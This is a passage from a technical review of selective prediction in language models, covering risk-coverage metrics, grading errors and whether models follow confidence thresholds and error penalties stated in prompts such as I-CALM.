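B has the lower (better) AURC despite its poor ranking. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking puts the systems in the right order here, but the remaining excess still depends on accuracy. An excess of 0.1 would be much better than chance for A and slightly worse than chance for B.

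Gu and Hopkins propose a measure called refinement. It equals the area under the ROC curve when no scores are tied, although they list that area among the measures with the flaw. For methods that change the answers as well as the scores, as prompts do, they recommend reporting an area measure alongside refinement.

Risk at a fixed coverage also depends on both accuracy and ranking, but it is easy to interpret and avoids averaging over coverages that nobody would use. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that a score can have a good ROC area and still fail at strict error targets. On biomedical questions, scores based on entropy or token probability could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer.

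Utility adds the placement of the threshold. If a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and abstaining earns nothing, the average score per question is

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

Utility is positive only if the share of given answers that are right exceeds t. In one of Terven and colleagues' tests, a filter answered 40.2% of the TriviaQA questions with a risk of 23.0%. At t = 0.65, its utility was 0.402 × (1 − 0.230 − 0.65) = 0.048. The formula works only at a single threshold, so a test should calculate the utility at each threshold and then average the results.

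A better ranking doesn't guarantee positive utility. Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer that raised the area under the ROC curve on NQ-Open from 0.648 to 0.787. The scorer's average utility was still −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than never answering. They had calibrated both the scorer and the filter on TriviaQA, so the thresholds may not have suited the NQ-Open questions.

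| Measure | Depends on accuracy | Depends on ranking | Depends on where the threshold falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | Yes | No | No |
| ROC area | No | Yes | No |
| AURC or excess AURC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk at fixed coverage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utility at t | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Risk at fixed coverage is the most direct measure for detecting a shift. Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve then help explain the shift. Utility is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a prompt.

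### Coarse scores, failed outputs and grading errors

Models often state only a few different confidences, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which leaves gaps in the curve. These are some of the points that Ortiz measured with the full set of video frames:

| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.63 | 263 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
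| 0.83 | 189 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.63 to 0.71 removes 72 answers, while raising it from 0.71 to 0.83 removes only two. No threshold gives 50% coverage, because 137 answers have confidences at or very near 0.9. To compare prompts at 50% coverage, the experimenter has to choose among tied answers. Zhang and colleagues chose at random. Doing the same with Ortiz's data would give an expected risk of 8.3%, but the random choice alone would vary the result by about one percentage point either way. Averaging over many random choices removes this noise, though it can't rank the tied answers.

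Scores based on repeated samples can also give many answers the same value. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. A probe gave these answers different scores, which is one reason to collect more than one kind of score.

Coarse scores can also make comparisons between prompts at the same threshold misleading. When Ortiz cut the frames from between 15 and 18 to six, the risk at a threshold of 0.71 hardly changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. With all the frames, choosing randomly among tied answers to reach 53.7% coverage would give a risk of about 8.5%. Fewer frames therefore look slightly worse at the same coverage, although the difference is little more than one error.

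Outputs that a program can't read cause a different distortion. Ortiz counted three such failures among the 300 outputs as abstentions. That hardly matters at 1%, but if a prompt with a complicated format failed on 10% of the questions, the model would seem to abstain more. If the failures were mostly on hard questions, the model would also seem good at choosing which questions to answer. A test should count these failures separately, and it helps to draw the curve twice, once with them as low-confidence errors and once without them.

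Grading errors can raise a curve or create a false shift. Zhang and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human labels on 300 outputs, and the two agreed on 273. In 25 of the other 27 cases, the grader marked a right answer wrong, and in only one did it mark a wrong answer right. If a grader marks 8% of right answers wrong, a true risk of 20% appears as 26.4%, and even a set of entirely right answers appears to have a risk of 8%. If the grader marks 8% of right answers wrong under one prompt and 4% under another, two prompts with the same true risk of 20% appear to differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the difference in the sample-size example.

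Grading errors matter less when they affect both sides of a comparison equally. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 right answers that exact text matching had marked wrong. Correcting them only reduced the trained scorer's advantage in utility on TriviaQA from 0.0183 to 0.0180, because the scorer and the filter were choosing among the same answers. Two prompts produce different answers, so their grading errors may not cancel. This is another reason to have humans blindly label a sample from each.

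### What each result would support

A reliable difference in risk at one matched coverage is enough to refute the claim that the weights alone determine the frontier, as long as a poor confidence score doesn't explain the difference. Other patterns support narrower claims.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The operating points differ, but the curves agree within narrow intervals for every score | These prompts move the model along one frontier |
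| The intervals include both zero and differences large enough to matter | None, because the test is too small |
| Risk falls at every chosen coverage, accuracy rises and the ROC area stays the same | The prompt shifts the frontier by improving the answers |
| Risk falls at every chosen coverage, accuracy stays the same and the ROC area rises | The prompt shifts the frontier by improving the ranking |
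| Risk falls with one score but not with the others | The prompt shifts that score's frontier, but the best obtainable curve may not have moved |
| The curves cross, with reliable differences on both sides | The frontier depends on the prompt, and the better prompt depends on the coverage |
| The answers that the model chooses to give have a higher risk than the same number of top-scoring answers | The model's decisions are worse than its score allows |
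| The answers that the model chooses to give have a lower risk than the same number of top-scoring answers | The decisions reflect information that the score lacks |
| Only one of several wordings produces a difference | That wording may have an effect, but the instruction in general may not |
| The best prompt's advantage disappears on new questions | None, because chance can explain why it came first |

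## Whether models obey thresholds and penalties stated in the prompt

A prompt can move a model along its frontier only if the model acts on its confidence. The most direct way to ask for this is to state how sure the model should be before it answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding such statements to the tests that developers already use. They argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". They would add a line to each question telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. The line would also give the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". By the payoff rule, answering then pays off exactly when the chance of being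 right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

If a test penalises errors but the prompt doesn't state the penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher will depend on the penalty chosen. If the prompt states the confidence threshold t, a single model can adjust when it answers and do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it without asking for a confidence figure, by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. Coverage should fall as t rises, and at least a fraction t of the answers given should be right. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models behave this way.

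### Penalties that barely change abstention

RiskEval, the test described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a scoring rule in which a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A model that maximized its expected score would answer when it was at least about 9% sure at the lowest penalty and at least about 99% sure at the highest.

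Abstention, stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed as the penalty varied. Neither did the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy where a risk-coverage curve plots risk. As far as the test could detect, the penalties neither moved the models along their risk-coverage curves nor shifted the curves. The samples for Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K had only 128 questions per penalty, so small changes could have gone unnoticed, but following the payoff rule would have required large ones.

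To compare scores across penalties, the researchers divided the average score by one plus the penalty. The result, normalised utility, is the same as the utility at t defined earlier, with t as the payoff threshold. With 10% accuracy and a penalty of 10, a model that answers everything gets 0.10 − 0.91 = −0.81, while one that never answers gets 0. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if a simple rule had compared its stated confidence with the threshold and decided for it. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

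| Model | Average stated confidence | Utility from its own decisions | Utility with the threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

GPT-5-mini would have avoided most of its loss by acting on its stated confidence. The remaining loss of 0.087 comes from wrong answers given with very high stated confidence, and never answering would have been better still. Gemini-2.5-Flash was so overconfident that it would have kept more than half of its loss even if it had followed the rule perfectly. GPT-5-nano's loss gets close to zero mainly because its stated confidence rarely passes the threshold, so the rule withholds almost all of its answers.

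On GPQA Diamond at high penalties, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions. On GSM8K, applying the threshold slightly lowered the model's score because it was right more often than its stated confidence implied.

The basic prompt told the models to provide their best answer, which might have discouraged abstaining. A second version also told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this changed little.

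*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reported similar behaviour in six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, MMLU (a general knowledge test) and GPQA. In one setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only if it was at least 89% sure. The table gives average scores per question in this setting.

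| Prompt | Medical exams | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores not mentioned, no option to abstain | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scores stated, with an option to abstain | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Steps of the decision listed in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Separate prompts for answer, confidence and decision | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the scores helped slightly. In a more extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still abstained on only 6 to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu, Tam and colleagues kept the same scoring but replaced the questions with a pure bet on one of four options, the models declined 93 to 99% of the time. The models could work out when a bet was bad, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

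Splitting the task across several prompts helped much more. The model first answered without an option to abstain, then estimated its chance of being right, and finally received that estimate with the payoffs and decided whether to answer or abstain. The prompt that produced the answers was unchanged, so the improvement came from withholding more of them. The models also calculated expected values far more often. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, answering at 95% confidence is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, but a model that skips this calculation might decide that losing 8 points is too great a risk.

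Separate prompts also had problems. Under the milder penalty of 4 points, GPT-4o scored −1.12 on GPQA, far worse than its −0.05 under the penalty of 8. This is probably because many of its stated confidences fell between the two thresholds, 80% and 89%, so it answered most questions under the milder penalty and very few under the harsher one. When right answers earned 8 points and wrong ones lost only 1, the models did slightly worse with separate prompts than without any option to abstain, because they still declined questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

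Reasoning models showed the same pattern. With the 8-point penalty, DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68 on GPQA when the prompt didn't mention the scores, −1.41 when it did, and −0.23 with separate prompts.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found that models use their confidence and respond to stated thresholds. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when free to do so, so the results describe models that were already willing to abstain.

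In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The main confidence score was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence from Phase 1 predicted abstention much better than the questions' difficulty or topic did. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

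Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt gave no threshold. That figure is uncertain, since the coefficients in their supplement for a statistical model that uses only confidence imply about 56%. GPT-4o also shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, so it sometimes answered at low confidence and abstained at high confidence.

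In Phase 3, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the two probabilities were close, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. Adding this difference while Gemma processed new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest subtraction to 7.0% with the strongest addition.

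A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of this effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. I would read the 67.1% cautiously, because Gemma picks its most probable option, so a measure that includes the probability of abstaining is already close to the decision. The intervention was also built from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may have changed Gemma's readiness to answer as much as its confidence of being right.

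The effect on risk was small. As Gemma's coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, the share of its answers that were correct fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma would have done almost as well by withholding answers at random.

Phase 4 tested stated thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt told the model to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and the model's Phase 1 confidence affected abstention about equally.

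It didn't apply the threshold literally, though. According to the fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o would decline half of such questions when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. The corresponding figures were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction.

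Higher thresholds also made GPT-4o's answers more reliable, but only by about 1.1 percentage points for each ten-point rise in the threshold. If 64% of its answers were right at a threshold of zero, about 74% would be right at a threshold of 90%, far below the minimum of 90% that behavioural calibration requires.

With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate, 100%. Because they chose the prompt this way, the result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold but doesn't show whether it usually does.

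### How far GPT-4o fell short of its own frontier

In Phase 2, GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right, only 5.4 points better than when it answered everything. Kumaran and colleagues don't compare this with what a threshold on its confidence score would have achieved, but their figures allow an estimate if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

The main text gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence, which corresponds to a d' of 1.81. At 43.4% coverage, a threshold on this score would let through 64% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones, so about 94% of the given answers would be right. GPT-4o would then have fallen 25 points short of its frontier.

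That estimate is almost certainly too high. Kumaran and colleagues report the 0.90 with the calibration questions, but their supplement gives 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions. The difference is much too large to be chance, and the other three models show similar gaps, which they don't explain. With 0.746, d' is 0.94 and about 82% of the given answers would be right. The table extends the estimate to two other models, using the areas for the test questions.

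| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Coverage in Phase 2 | Given answers that were right | Estimate for a threshold on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 86% |

All three models chose when to answer less well than their confidence scores would have allowed. Gemma's shortfall is about 1 or 3 points, depending on whether its published counts or its published coverage is right, since the two disagree. Gemma also had less to gain from a threshold, because the area for its confidence score was only 0.631.

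GPT-4o's shortfall of about 13 points is too large to be sampling error. The model gave 434 answers, so the 95% interval for its accuracy on them runs from about 65% to 73%. Changes in its answers between the two phases can't easily explain the shortfall either. In Phase 2, GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice was still the most probable of the four answers on 82.0% of all questions, and on a larger share of the questions it answered. To account for 13 points, most of the changes on the answered questions would have had to turn right answers into wrong ones.

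A more serious problem is that the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and told the model to abstain if it found no clearly correct one. GPT-4o may therefore have been checking for trick questions as well as estimating its chance of being right. Without this warning, it might have made better choices about when to abstain.

The model may also have relied partly on a poor signal. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. For GPT-4o, the area under the ROC curve for stated confidence was only 0.546. If GPT-4o had used a threshold on stated confidence to decide when to answer, about 67% of its answers would have been right at this coverage. It actually got 69.1% right, which is much closer to 67% than to 82%.

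### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

If models don't follow thresholds by default, a developer might train them to. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each training prompt included the instruction from Kalai and colleagues with a random threshold, and the model was rewarded by the stated scoring rule. Training made the model abstain more overall, even at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered. Its abstention rate didn't depend on the threshold.

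They had more success training the model to state its confidence and leaving the comparison with the threshold to a rule outside the model. Their reward averages the score over all thresholds. For a stated confidence p, it is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained model gained more from this selection than GPT-5 did. The measure was the logarithm of the factor by which abstaining raised the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. It was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. GPT-5 may still have solved far more of the problems, because the measure compares each model only with itself.

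Wu, Liu and colleagues attributed their earlier failure to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced it to the training method, which, like TruthRL, normalizes rewards by their standard deviation within each group. This normalization makes the size of the penalty matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

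He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down both rewards and penalties for high thresholds. Scaling both by the same factor doesn't change when answering is better than refusing.

The resulting version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the threshold in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight sets of questions. The share of given answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the stated 90%. If these averages described one set of questions with unchanged answers, the model would have withheld 30 more answers per hundred questions at the higher threshold, about 16 of them wrong. That is 54%, compared with the 32% expected from random withholding, so the model had some ability to pick out its wrong answers.

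### Why the results conflict

Differences between models can't fully explain why some experiments found obedience and others didn't, because GPT-4o produced both results. It responded to the thresholds Kumaran and colleagues set, but when Wu, Tam and colleagues announced a penalty of 8 points, its score on GPQA rose only from −3.34 to −3.21. If its answers were otherwise unchanged and it chose which ones to withhold at least as well as chance, it withheld only about 2 to 4% of them. Similarly, GPT-5 mini was rigid in RiskEval, but its coverage changed when Zong and colleagues announced rewards for abstaining.

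The two experiments with GPT-4o differ in how they described the stakes. A model can compare its confidence with a stated threshold directly, but it has to convert a penalty into a threshold first. I find this the most convincing single explanation, because Wu, Tam and colleagues showed that models handle payoffs well in a pure bet and much better when a separate prompt asks for the decision. Two other differences could have contributed. The experiments used different questions, and Kumaran and colleagues asked for only a number as the reply, while Wu, Tam and colleagues asked for reasoning first.

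Wording also matters, since paraphrasing alone made Gemma respond to thresholds. RiskEval used only two wordings, and the more explicit one did not help. The models are therefore less likely to have merely misunderstood the basic prompt, but another wording might still have worked.

Question difficulty is a weaker explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models got so few questions right that the best policy at high penalties would have been to abstain on nearly everything, which requires no fine judgement. Difficulty does matter indirectly, through overconfidence. The average stated confidence of Qwen3-Next's thinking version on that exam was 93.5%, above the 91% threshold for answering at a penalty of 10. Its stated confidence therefore often called for answering, and its mistake in those cases was overconfidence rather than a failure to act on its confidence.

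The choice of models also exaggerates the conflict, because Kumaran and colleagues excluded the model that rarely abstained, while RiskEval kept such models. The models in these comparisons that were not specially trained for the task date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow thresholds and penalties better.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving one model the same questions with only a threshold, only the equivalent penalty, or both, each in several wordings.

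Until models reliably obey a threshold stated in the prompt, a developer can apply it outside the model, but this requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that stated confidence doesn't do this reliably across model families. For DeepSeek in one setting, average stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. No threshold on such a score would lower risk much, so the developer would need a different score, such as token probability or agreement among samples.

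## Whether prompts can improve the choice of which factual questions to answer

A prompt might help a model choose which questions to answer even if the model ignores the exact stakes, for instance by having it assess its confidence. Zong and colleagues wrote the I-CALM prompt for this purpose and tested it on models without changing their weights.

### What I-CALM tells the model

The prompt begins with five norms: tell the truth, treat topics with humility, assume nothing without evidence, take responsibility for one's words, and value reason and clarity. It then gives the payoffs as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The model must state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, including the forced answer it adds after abstaining.

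Under the payoff rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1) = 70%. The prompt doesn't give this threshold. It instructs the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, and a model that is 60% confident in an answer might not treat that instruction as applicable.

The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a plain prompt that allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no payoffs, norms or confidence, and with a threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage as I-CALM. The stated confidences came from a separate prompt without payoffs or norms.

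In the table, J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Zong and colleagues don't report d' or, for most of these rows, accuracy with forced answers included, but both can be calculated from their published rates.

| Model and method | Coverage | Risk | J | d' | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain prompt | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 | 1.08 | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 | 1.22 | 45% |
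| GPT-5 mini, confidence threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 | 1.34 | 46% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, plain prompt | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 | 0.90 | 57% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 | 1.17 | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, confidence threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.328 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 | 1.34 | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 | 0.70 | 30% |

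With the plain prompt, Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few for a useful comparison. A threshold on Llama's token probabilities did worse than one on its stated confidence, with a risk of 60.5% at the same coverage as I-CALM.

I-CALM's main result is an average increase in J of 28.7% over the best threshold at matched coverage. J fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the average mostly reflects Llama, the weakest of the three models. Compared with the threshold on stated confidence, I-CALM's risk was 3.2 points higher for GPT-5 mini, 0.8 points lower for Gemini and 5.6 points lower for Llama. Each risk has a 95% interval of about ±1 point, so the difference for Gemini could easily be due to chance.

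### How worse guesses raise J

Besides depending on the threshold, J shares a problem with d'. Both measures use the forced guess to decide whether a withheld answer was right, so if a prompt makes those guesses worse, the model seems to have withheld fewer right answers.

This explains Gemini's apparent gain over the plain prompt. I-CALM and the plain prompt gave almost the same coverage and risk, and under both the model correctly answered about 48% of all questions without being forced. Someone using the model would therefore have noticed no improvement. J rose from 0.306 to 0.380 and d' from 0.90 to 1.17 because fewer of the forced guesses were right, about 22% under I-CALM compared with 31% under the plain prompt.

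Zong and colleagues' test of individual norms gives a more extreme case. With only the norm against assumptions without evidence, GPT-5 mini had a risk of 36.5%, compared with 35.5% with all five norms. Its coverage, calculated from the total score, was almost the same, at about 56%. But its accuracy when forced to answer fell from 45.0% to 38.6%. The published figures imply a J of about 0.59 for the single norm, far above the 0.444 for the full prompt, even though a slightly larger share of the answers given were wrong.

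Llama's gain is harder to dismiss. Its risk at matched coverage fell by 5.6 points, a comparison that doesn't depend on forced guesses. Under I-CALM, the model correctly answered 21.7% of all questions without being forced, compared with 19.2% when the threshold determined which questions it answered. Even if its forced guesses had raised overall accuracy to the 30% measured with the threshold, d' would have been about 1.0, still above 0.70.

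That still doesn't prove that I-CALM shifted Llama's frontier, because the model's decisions may have drawn on information that its stated confidence lacked.

### One frontier for GPT-5 mini

Zong and colleagues published enough results for GPT-5 mini to compare its risk-coverage frontiers under three prompts. The first prompt gave payoffs only for right and wrong answers, the second added the reward for abstaining, and the third was the full I-CALM prompt. For each prompt, they ranked every answer, including forced ones, by the model's stated confidence. They used a fifth of the questions to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep risk below a target, and tested them on the rest.

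| Target risk | Payoffs for answers only | With reward for abstaining | Full I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% risk at 20% coverage | 17% risk at 25% coverage | 14% risk at 16% coverage |
| 30% | 24% risk at 43% coverage | 25% risk at 44% coverage | 24% risk at 43% coverage |
| 40% | 34% risk at 60% coverage | 35% risk at 61% coverage | 34% risk at 58% coverage |

At similar coverages, the risks are nearly identical. The separate prompt used for the threshold baseline had a risk of 32.3% at 56.4% coverage, which matches the 32 to 33% obtained by linear interpolation between the points in the table. All four prompts therefore seem to share a frontier at middle coverages, though small differences could remain.

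Over much of the middle range of stated confidence, answers at or above the same confidence level were more often right under I-CALM than under the other two prompts. This improvement in calibration barely changed how answers ranked by confidence, so the prompts' curves differ when plotted against stated confidence but nearly coincide when plotted against coverage.

GPT-5 mini's own decisions under I-CALM were about three points worse than this frontier, so the prompt moved the model roughly along the frontier without improving on it.

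The model's reported operating points lie near one common curve, which agrees with this. Across the many payoffs tested, some prompts with and without norms happened to give similar coverage. Coverages of 66.0 to 67.7% with norms had risks of 40.8 to 41.4%, and coverages of 64.8 to 68.9% without norms had risks of 40.0 to 41.8%. At similar coverage, the norms made no visible difference to risk.

The paper calls this model GPT-5 mini, but an appendix gives the identifier of GPT-5.5, which leaves some doubt about which model it was.

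### What each part of the prompt contributes

Zong and colleagues also removed each part of I-CALM in turn, again with GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | Risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without norms | 69% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

Removing the norms or the payoffs raised both coverage and risk, as making the model less cautious would. The version without payoffs may have been slightly better than the common curve. Its risk was about two points lower than that of another version with the same coverage, which rewarded abstaining but had no norms and no penalty for errors.

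When the prompt gave norms and payoffs but didn't ask for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and got 26% of those wrong. Both figures are worse than with the plain prompt, which gave 29% coverage and 22% risk. Leaving out the request for confidence seems to have made the model worse at choosing which answers to withhold. This is the clearest case among these results of a prompt making decisions worse. It isn't clear whether the frontier also moved, because the model gave no confidence scores under that prompt.

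Changing the size of the payoffs had much less effect than including them. The next table shows the results when Zong and colleagues multiplied one payoff at a time by 100, without norms. The coverages in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | When the model should answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | At least 70% sure | 69% |
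| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | At least 1.4% sure | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | At least 99.4% sure | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 43% |

A hundredfold penalty had no effect on coverage. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found much the same across its range of penalties. The reward for abstaining had the most influence, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when "I don't know" was worth 40 times as much as a right answer.

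Smaller changes to the prompt show the same thing. When a prompt offered no reward for abstaining, adding one of 0.2 cut coverage from 84.8% to 68.8%. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8, which lifts the rational confidence threshold for answering from 60% to 90%, cut coverage only to 64.8%. When the prompt also included the norms, coverage rose slightly over this range, from 58.9% to 60.5%.

As a result, the model's operating point doesn't suit the payoffs stated in the prompt. A model that never answers scores 0.4 points per question. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini scored 0.338, Gemini 0.369 and Llama 0.208. GPT-5 mini's answers under the plain prompt would have scored 0.446 by the same payoffs, although Zong and colleagues consider its low coverage there impractical. Most of the loss came from obscure facts. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini scored about 0.49 points per question on the third of questions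 about the most popular subjects, but about 0.18 on the third about the least popular.

### Results across 15 combinations

Zong and colleagues compared the three payoff prompts again, using five models on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. J was highest under I-CALM in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with the prompt that gave payoffs only for answers, I-CALM also had lower risk in 14 combinations and equal risk in the other.

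The exception for J was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified. Adding the norms raised the share of wrong answers it withheld from 35% to 45%, but cut the share of right answers it gave from 83% to 67%. On TriviaQA, three of the models got less than 16% of their answers wrong to begin with, and none of them changed much.

Most of these results, though impressively consistent, don't show whether the frontier moved. Coverage usually fell as the prompts added parts, and moving along a fixed curve to lower coverage would also reduce risk. A higher J could come from a better-placed threshold or from worse forced guesses.

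Zong and colleagues matched coverage for three models on SimpleQA-Verified, and the results resemble those on PopQA. I-CALM's risk was 2.5 points higher than the threshold's for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 points lower for Gemini and 2.5 points lower for Llama. With only 1,000 questions, the intervals are two to three points either way, too wide to confirm any of these differences.

### Prompts that change only the confidence score

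A second prompt can also ask the model to check an answer it has already chosen. Because this can't change the answer, any effect on the curve must come from how the answers are ranked. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested this with five models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each model first chose the option with the highest average token likelihood. The new score was P(True) for that option.

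On ARC-Challenge, self-checking cut Qwen-7B's risk at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. The model chose the right option 60.2% of the time, so no ranking of its answers could have cut this risk below 1 − 0.602/0.8 = 24.8%. At 50% coverage, self-checking cut risk from 36.2% to 12.1%. The share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 10% rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

Part of this gain reflects a weak baseline. The area under the ROC curve was 0.555 for average likelihood, barely better than chance, and 0.886 for self-checking. Scoring each option by its total likelihood instead of its average, which needs no second prompt, gave a risk of 23.5% at 80% coverage. The lowest risk possible with the original answers was 24.8%, so this method must also have chosen better answers. At 50% coverage, self-checking still had a lower risk, 12.1% compared with 14.8% for total likelihood.

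Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Self-checking reduced Qwen-7B's risk at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but total likelihood gave a lower risk, 37.5%. For TinyLlama, self-checking lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.562 to 0.363, which means the model usually rated its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may well rate it as true when prompted to check its answer.

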